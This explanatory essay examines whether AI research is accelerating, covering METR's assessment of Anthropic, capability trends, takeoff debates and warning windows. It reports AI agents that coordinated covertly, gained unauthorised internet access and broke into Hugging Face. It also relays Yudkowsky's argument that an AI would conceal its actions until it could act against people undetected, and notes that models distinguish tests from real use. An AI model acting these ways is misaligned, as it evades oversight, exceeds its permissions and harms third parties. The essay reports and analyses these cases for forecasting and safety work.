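Tests of AI models show progress speeding up twice, once across the industry in 2024 and again at Anthropic in late 2025. It is harder to tell how much of the speedup was caused by AI. AI did little AI research in 2024, so the first speedup must have had other causes. The best evidence on the second comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, but Anthropic kept most of the key material out of the published version.

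### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

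According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees, though it did not test the models itself. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Anyone who follows only public releases misses models already helping with research inside the company.

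Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Success on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, can overstate how useful a model is. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A constant overstatement would not affect the acceleration, because it would apply equally before and after October 2025. But if models have lately improved more at passing tests than at doing work people want, the real acceleration is smaller than the measured one.

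### What the index measures

The main published evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the calculation behind a similar index of mathematical ability. Each model has an ability θ (theta). Each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply success depends on ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then

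1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty gets it right 88% of the time. Epoch AI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the models' actual results.

In METR's main analysis, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

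The assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. A model that solves problems no earlier model could solve is better, but how much better depends on how much harder those problems are than the rest. Placing the hard problems further apart on the scale makes recent gains look larger, and placing them closer together can turn an acceleration into a straight line, even though the ranking of the models stays the same. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated. The best models already get most questions right, so the latest scores depend on the few that remain.

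When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It is also possible that Anthropic really has sped up more than its competitors. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

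### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's scores contain signs of both a one-off jump and a steeper trend.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 points above the company's previous trend. Scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of that trend. Anthropic also fitted two straight lines to its scores, trying different models as the point where the slope changes. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

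Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about one point above the old trend, within the usual scatter. This doesn't show that the acceleration had ended, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so didn't change Anthropic's best score. It also came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development.

Anthropic did not repeat the jump with the next internal model it described, known only as Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calculates that Model 2's lead of 1.5 points on AECI represents only about a month of progress, but suspects that the score understates the model's abilities, because Anthropic meant it for internal use and may not have trained it in a broad range of skills.

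Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though he considers that a valid reading of the public data alone.

Both readings may be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the slope changes ten weeks later, to give Mythos Preview time to affect research, the factor is 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

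METR fits a single change of slope, with the pace doubling in late 2025 and then holding steady, which would mean a one-off rise in research speed. In dprkay's reading, the pace was still rising in the autumn of 2026, which would mean the start of continuing acceleration. The data cover too few models to tell which reading is right.

### Trends across the industry

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a definite date), predicted four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early results, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. This is stricter than fitting all the data at once, because a sufficiently flexible curve can fit almost any set of past results.

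Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (explained below) and an index of mathematical ability. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that accelerate continuously also predicted well, so these data do not show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

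On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on the test may not have sped up because companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

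METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the recent doubling time as roughly four months.

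Anthropic's examples suggest that the pace of improvement rose early and has not kept rising. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, roughly 22 times as long. A year after that, Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks, eight times as long as Sonnet 3.7's. Task length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they give no sign of further acceleration.

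The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and the Opus 4.6 estimate soon made that look much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because METR's test has few very long tasks and the best models can already do most of the others. Time horizons therefore show the change of 2024 clearly but cannot confirm another one in late 2025.

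Training a model for a benchmark can raise its score, but revenue is harder to raise this way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The total can grow faster even if no company does, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic is becoming a larger share of the total.

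Capability trends can mislead in the same way. A trend line fitted to the best model from any developer at each date gets steeper when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead, even if no company has changed its pace.

### How much AI helps people work

These scores don't show why models improved faster. One possible cause is that AI helps researchers get more done, and experiments and surveys about people's work test this. The first three rows of this table come from METR's experiments with software developers. The speeds are calculated from METR's figures for how long tasks took, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*.

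| Period | Evidence | Work with AI compared with work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Experiment | 0.84 times as fast (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025 | Experiment, some of the same developers | 1.22 times as fast (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025 | Experiment, new developers | 1.04 times as fast (0.92 to 1.18) |
| February–April 2026 | Survey of technical workers, value of work | 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (medians) |
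| February–April 2026 | Same survey, speed of tasks | 3 times as fast (median) |
| April 2026 | Poll of Anthropic staff | about 4 times as productive |
| October 2026 | Polls of Anthropic staff | about 12 times as fast |

The experiments provide the best causal evidence because they randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. But they are becoming hard to run. In a February update, METR (2026) quoted a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. When developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the speed-up. METR said the true speed-up on those tasks could be much higher.

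In the spring of 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but the dashboard may add little to the project. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, and the typical respondent estimated a much smaller gain in value than in speed. The median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

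METR gives several reasons why even the value figures may be too high. Developers in its early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

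Anthropic's internal polls are even weaker evidence. The April figure comes from 130 responses on Slack, and in October staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not said exactly what the April poll asked or how long people spent answering.

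The rise between the two polls may still reflect a real increase. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in both polls, their actual gain tripled in six months. But part of the rise could come from differences in the questions or in who answered, and people who now spend their days on tasks that suit AI may find it hard to imagine working without it.

The survey of technical workers and METR's finding at Anthropic are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic is unusual. If labour and compute matter equally and software supplies half of progress, staff who get twice as much done make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra estimated that explaining the doubling would take a labour multiplier of about ten. Anthropic's researchers have better models than the public, use them more heavily, and had another six months of improvement after the survey. If these differences don't explain the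 gap, something besides AI must have contributed more than METR thinks.

Records of discoveries provide further evidence that doesn't rely on test scores or self-reports. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. These records began before AI was useful, so they provide a baseline. But a field can also produce more discoveries because more people are looking, or because they report smaller ones. And even if AI has sped up work in cybersecurity or mathematics, that would not show that AI research has sped up.

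### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, companies began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more compute for each answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes happened within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. AI doing research is an unlikely explanation for the acceleration, since Anthropic estimates that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026.

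The acceleration was also clearest in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers. If researchers had become more productive at everything, the gains should have been more even. The flat WeirdML trend fits the reinforcement learning explanation, but it is weak evidence because the data are so limited.

Gains from reinforcement learning may also fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold with little effect on its other training, but one that already uses half can at most double it. dprkay thinks the share may now be too high to double again.

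People seem to have started the second acceleration too. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

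METR was more confident that Anthropic had not got faster by scaling up training compute more quickly. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation and makes the 80% figure more plausible. The effect of a new method found in late 2025 would normally have worn off, so something else had to keep the pace high through 2026, and AI's share of the work was growing quickly at the time. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more.

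Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one thought it was probably the biggest factor. However, Anthropic was also hiring during the baseline period, so hiring explains the acceleration only if Anthropic began hiring faster or hired much better people. Another researcher favoured a different explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

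A shift of compute from safety work to capabilities could also have contributed. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between the two, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

The share of the rise caused by AI determines how much AI speeds up progress. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI caused only half of the rise, the factor would be about 1.3.

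### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can partly check the figure of 1.9, because METR was able to publish the AECI scores, but they cannot check the 80%. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report. The missing material also includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this finding largely on trust too.

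Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Full publication might not have settled the question of cause. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it.

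There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access in future if it criticised redactions.

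Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

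People who doubt that AI caused the faster progress still have to explain it. Davidson argues that if AI contributed less labour than METR thinks, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would also strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion, unless the extra progress came from a temporary source of easy gains. The growth in reinforcement learning may have been one such source.

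## What does a smooth past trend show about the future?

A smooth past trend in AI capabilities over calendar time cannot show how fast future research will go. Before the recent speed-up at Anthropic, capabilities had risen for years along fairly straight lines, with a bend in 2024. Many people find this reassuring because they expect progress to stay smooth and leave time to react, but they are assuming that research will not speed up sharply.

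### Two factors behind one line

Progress per calendar year is the product of two things:

progress per calendar year = progress per effective research year × effective research years per calendar year

When progress plotted against calendar time forms a straight line, it shows only that research per year multiplied by progress per unit of research stayed constant. Suppose a company's hiring and chip purchases raise its research per year by 50% annually, while its models' scores rise at a constant rate. Progress per unit of research must then be falling by a third each year. Extending the line assumes that these two changes will keep cancelling out. The line will flatten if hiring and chip purchases slow down, and steepen if AI adds research faster than ideas get harder to find.

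Past trends are weak evidence about the second possibility, because AI did very little of the research behind them. Forecasters can learn from them how much progress research brings when people do it, but almost nothing about how much research will get done once AI does most of the work.

### Two laboratories, one straight line

Two hypothetical laboratories have models that always gain ten points on a capability test per effective research year. Research speed never changes at the first, while at the second AI initially makes research 0.3% faster, and this speedup doubles with every ten points gained.

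| Calendar year | Score with steady research | Score with AI feedback | Research speed with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.1 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 40 | 40.7 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 51.4 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 60 | 63.0 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 70 | 76.9 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 80 | 100.9 | 4.3 |

After five years, the second laboratory is only 1.4 points ahead. Someone who saw only its scores would not notice anything unusual, because a straight line rising 10.3 points a year passes within 0.4 points of every yearly score.

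Real scores are much less precise than that. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on its capabilities index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as half a year of progress at recent rates.

Suppose that scores in the example typically miss the trend by two points in either direction. In year 6, the second laboratory's score is 1.7 points above the extended line, which looks like ordinary scatter. In year 7 it is 5.3 points above, which is hard to dismiss. Research is by then 1.6 times as fast as at the start, and about 15 months later it is ten times as fast. (The rule has to break down soon afterwards, because it would make the score infinite less than five months after year 8.)

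Plotted against effective research time, the two laboratories' scores form the same straight line throughout.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

Researchers have argued about smooth trends mainly in terms of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that takeoff will be gradual. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles within two.

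Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. If output doubled in four years, it would grow by 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as much impact. Developers work hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow in small steps. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

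The disagreement affects how people should prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people who expect a slower takeoff have less need to get every technical detail right in advance and should invest more in being able to steer governments and companies as it happens.

A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could still seem abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI can do anything people can and AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it adds about 1% to the total. If human output stays constant, total output grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% over the next four years, then by 100% in the fifth. Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, but two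 thirds of the increase over those four years comes in the fourth. Anyone waiting for the four-year doubling as a warning would recognise it only just before the one-year doubling began.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2021 dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that some part of every development is continuous. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. But he argued that this continuity need not show up in anything people care about.

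In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if the multiple is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky used this contrast against Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Even if that is true, the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier.

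The comparison depends on how long a generation takes. At a multiple of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. A reactor can go through that many within minutes, but an AI laboratory with three-month rounds of improvement would take more than 170 years. Crossing a threshold produces sudden growth only if the rounds are very short or each one brings a large gain. Yudkowsky expects AI to meet these conditions once it can rewrite itself, while Christiano expects the rounds to speed up gradually.

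Yudkowsky's second argument is that a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting against people, because they might otherwise catch it. A chart of how well AI systems conceal their actions could therefore rise smoothly through the point where they started acting against people.

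World output might give no warning either. Yudkowsky expected it to stay on trend until AI ended the world, because regulation and other barriers delay the use of new technology. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could know in advance which measure to chart. Astral Codex Ten summarises his point as saying that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to measure. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly the results from a fixed budget improve. Yudkowsky agreed that the first measure would be interesting but was not convinced that it mattered.

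Christiano objected that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without making predictions that could fail. The two then struggled to find a bet that either could win before the end of the world. If they predict similar things for the next few years despite expecting very different futures, smooth progress over those years will do little to settle their disagreement.

### Continuous progress can still be fast

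Tom Davidson accepted the view that AI improves gradually but drew a less reassuring conclusion from it. His 2023 model of takeoff has no jump in capability, yet it predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and reach superintelligence less than a year later. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still very steep.

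The transition is fast in the model because it requires a limited increase in effective compute, which grows quickly. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every job would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though the factor could be anywhere between ten and a billion. In the model, effective compute grows about tenfold a year at first. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years, and AI's help with research shortens the time.

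One of Davidson's sample calculations shows how much that help could matter. Suppose 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the quality of AI software, and that a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AI can replace them. A company running 100 million AI researchers would still finish the next doubling in about a month. The calculation doesn't require a breakthrough, but it does assume that 100 million researchers can work usefully at once.

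Davidson's model estimated that AI would be able to do every job by about 2043, which now looks late. But the argument about steepness doesn't depend on that date. It shows that evidence against sudden jumps in progress is not enough to establish that there will be plenty of time.

### Would people see the pace double first?

Christiano argued that the acceleration should itself be gradual, which is a better defence of trend reasoning than simply claiming that past trends will continue. In his account, AI at some point doubles the pace of the whole field, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If some AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and Christiano expected the earlier one to arrive years before the other. On this view, people will see the pace double before it rises tenfold.

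Yudkowsky asked whether the doubling had to include slow human steps, such as journal editors approving papers. Christiano answered that the prediction was about total output, with all the real bottlenecks included, and conceded that it would be wrong if human gatekeepers came to dominate the process.

The defence depends on two other conditions. First, people have to use AI for research as it becomes capable of doing research. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to do this and then one day changed their minds. Second, investment has to grow fairly smoothly. He attributed the leap that DeepMind's AlphaGo made in computer Go to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, and said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

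So far, events have followed the order Christiano predicted. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and no one has reported a tenfold rise. AI companies are using AI for research as it improves, so the first condition holds.

However, people took a long time to recognise the doubling. METR estimated that Anthropic's trend became steeper in October 2025, but it didn't publish that estimate until November 2026. In spring 2026, analysts disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was above the existing trend. Todd reported that outside estimates put the model on Epoch AI's existing trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index put it well above. *Over eight months of progress in two* interpreted Anthropic's scores as half a year of normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun.

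A forecast from early 2026 shows how easily people could go wrong by extrapolating a trend. *METR Time Horizons* gave three projections for the length of tasks AI can complete. It could keep doubling every 3.5 months, return to doubling every seven months by the end of the year, or follow the seven-month trend METR originally estimated. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 11, and doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about 116. The essay said that if the faster pace continued, AI might make companies' research about twice as fast in early 2028. METR's figures imply that AI was already making progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in October 2026.

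If Christiano's illustration were right, people who needed a year to confirm the first doubling of the pace would find out only after it had risen tenfold. In the illustration, the pace doubles again after six months, then after another three months, then after another six weeks, so it reaches ten times the original between nine and ten months after it first doubles. The same rise takes about ten months in the example of the two laboratories.

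Part of the delay was avoidable. METR began its work inside Anthropic only in August 2026, and Anthropic had the scores of its unreleased models all along. Anthropic's public statements could also have been clearer. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that the company's August risk report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at roughly a factor of two.

The rest of the delay is statistical, because nobody can estimate a new slope until several models have come out after the change. METR's estimate still depends heavily on its assumptions. Better models may make the problem worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

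Christiano's defence is therefore a reason to expect some warning, but how useful the warning is depends on how long the next doubling takes. The Anthropic data are not enough to tell how long it will take, because they fit both a single rise in pace and the start of a continuing acceleration.

### The choice of scale

Even a perfectly measured trend can look straight or curved depending on the scale. In a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially.

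Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, with exponential improvements in intelligence bringing only linear improvements in design ability. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then at time T it is roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible, though not certain, and placed the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

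Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Each 400-point gain in Elo multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points per decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

The chess record alone cannot show that returns to intelligence diminish. Felten needs evidence about how much faster a better machine does research, and chess ratings don't measure that. People also designed all those chess programs, so the record doesn't show what happens when better programs help design their successors. But if Felten's equation did describe machine design, switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale would not bring the explosion back. Ord shows that a measure reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if its logarithm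 does.

Other features of a curve, such as whether it is straight, depend on the scale. Epoch AI analyses the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours. The same speed-up can also differ in size and date between measures. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

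Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average amount of work a system does before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90% of tasks right fails once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in a thousand. At 100%, the measure becomes infinite, although the system has only gone from almost perfect to perfect. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI could reliably do the kinds of task in METR's test at any length, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

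### What a finite record leaves open

Ord proves that even a long record of AI progress can't show whether progress will explode, unless forecasters make strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the returns to research at every future level of capability, and those returns could rise enough to make up for a weak start or fade after a strong one.

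Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the growth model based on powers of A, rising growth rates mean that the measure will become infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure reaches about 310 times its starting value after a year and is still finite at every date.

The six-month predictions that Epoch AI used to compare types of curve have the same problem. Curves that differ enormously after three years can be almost identical over six months, which helps explain why several of them predicted well.

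Ord still considers measurements useful. If a given improvement in AI increases the rate of progress more than proportionally, that is some evidence for an explosion. Further evidence comes from how this response changes over time, and from how far and how quickly rounds of improvement can shorten. But near the borderline, tiny differences lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Estimates of the returns to research effort have this problem because most of their ranges include values on both sides of 1.

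### Predictions in research years

A smooth past trend is more useful for predicting how much progress research will bring than for predicting when that progress will come. If a unit of research has brought a steady or slowly shrinking amount of progress for years, the next unit will probably bring a similar amount, and a huge leap from very little research would be surprising. Forecasters can also expect weaker versions of a capability to appear before stronger ones, as Christiano argued, though the time between them may be short.

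A forecast of this kind might be that a capability is two effective research years away. Converting that to a date requires a separate forecast of research speed. Both laboratories in the example need five effective research years to get from 50 points to 100, which takes five calendar years at the first and 3.1 at the second. The next 20 points take two effective research years at each, or two calendar years at the first and three and a half months at the second.

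Calendar trends remain useful over short periods. The straight line fitted to the second laboratory's first five years is less than two points too low after one more year, but 19 points too low after three. How far ahead a forecaster can safely extend the line depends on how quickly research speed is changing, which the line doesn't show.

Progress per unit of research could also change. AI systems that have to share a fixed stock of chips might make less progress per unit of research than people did while compute was growing, but AI systems with better judgement than any person might make more.

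## Which clock do human warning and response run on?

People respond to warnings mostly in calendar time. AI can shorten some of the work, such as testing a model or drafting a rule, but a legislature still has to debate and vote, and a factory still has to make whatever the response requires. If AI research speeds up, the danger arrives sooner while much of the response takes as long as before.

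### Five steps of a response

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its models will soon be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Somebody has to notice the result, and others have to verify it. The people with the power to act have to agree on what it means and decide what to do, and then somebody has to carry out the decision.

Detection of dangerous capabilities can speed up with AI research, because AI can run tests and read logs as fast as new models appear. But someone has to check the right systems and measure the right things. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules cover this use poorly or don't specify what to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

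Some kinds of warning take longer to verify than others. A single incident leaves records that investigators can read. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to do cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. A change in the pace of research takes longer to confirm because it shows up only over several models.

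Agreeing on what a warning means depends mostly on people. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. AI could help by summarising evidence or mediating between groups, and Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped people find common ground. But people still need time to understand an argument, and those who would lose money from a response have a reason to keep disputing it.

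A chief executive can decide in a day to pause a training run, but a legislature usually needs months. Some of that time exists so that people affected by a decision can object to it. AI could draft a bill in minutes, but this wouldn't shorten a required notice period.

Carrying out a decision can take minutes if it means switching off a model, or years if it means training inspectors and building laboratories.

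### The warning window

The warning window is the calendar time between a recognisable warning and the arrival of the dangerous capability it warns of. Suppose software efficiency must double five times in that time. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the window is 22.5 months whenever the warning comes. If AI does all the research and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the window is shorter the further the acceleration has gone when the warning comes.

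| Doublings completed before the warning | Window at a steady pace | Window with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 months | 14.0 months |
| 1 | 22.5 months | 10.6 months |
| 2 | 22.5 months | 8.1 months |
| 4 | 22.5 months | 4.7 months |

Every warning in the table comes five doublings before the danger. Measured by the research still to be done, the warning in the last row is by far the earliest, because each doubling takes about twice as much research as the one before. It leaves about 16 times as much research to be done before the danger as the warning in the first row does, but only a third as much time.

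A warning three doublings ahead leaves 10.5 months to respond if it arrives at the start. After four doublings, even a warning ten doublings ahead leaves only about six months.

For a response that takes twelve months, a warning at the start has to come at least four doublings ahead. One doubling later, it has to come at least seven ahead. After two doublings no warning is early enough, because all the remaining doublings in the model, however many there are, fit into about 11 months. (The model breaks down before that point, but the window has already become very short by then.)

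These windows apply only under full automation, which no company has reached, and they would be longer if they included the time it takes to train new models. If automation brought a one-off gain that tripled the pace on the first day, the windows of 14 and 4.7 months would shrink to 4.7 and 1.6 months.

When a real warning comes, nobody will know how many doublings remain. People who assume a steady pace will tend to overestimate how much time they have, and their error will grow as research accelerates.

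### One warning in 2026

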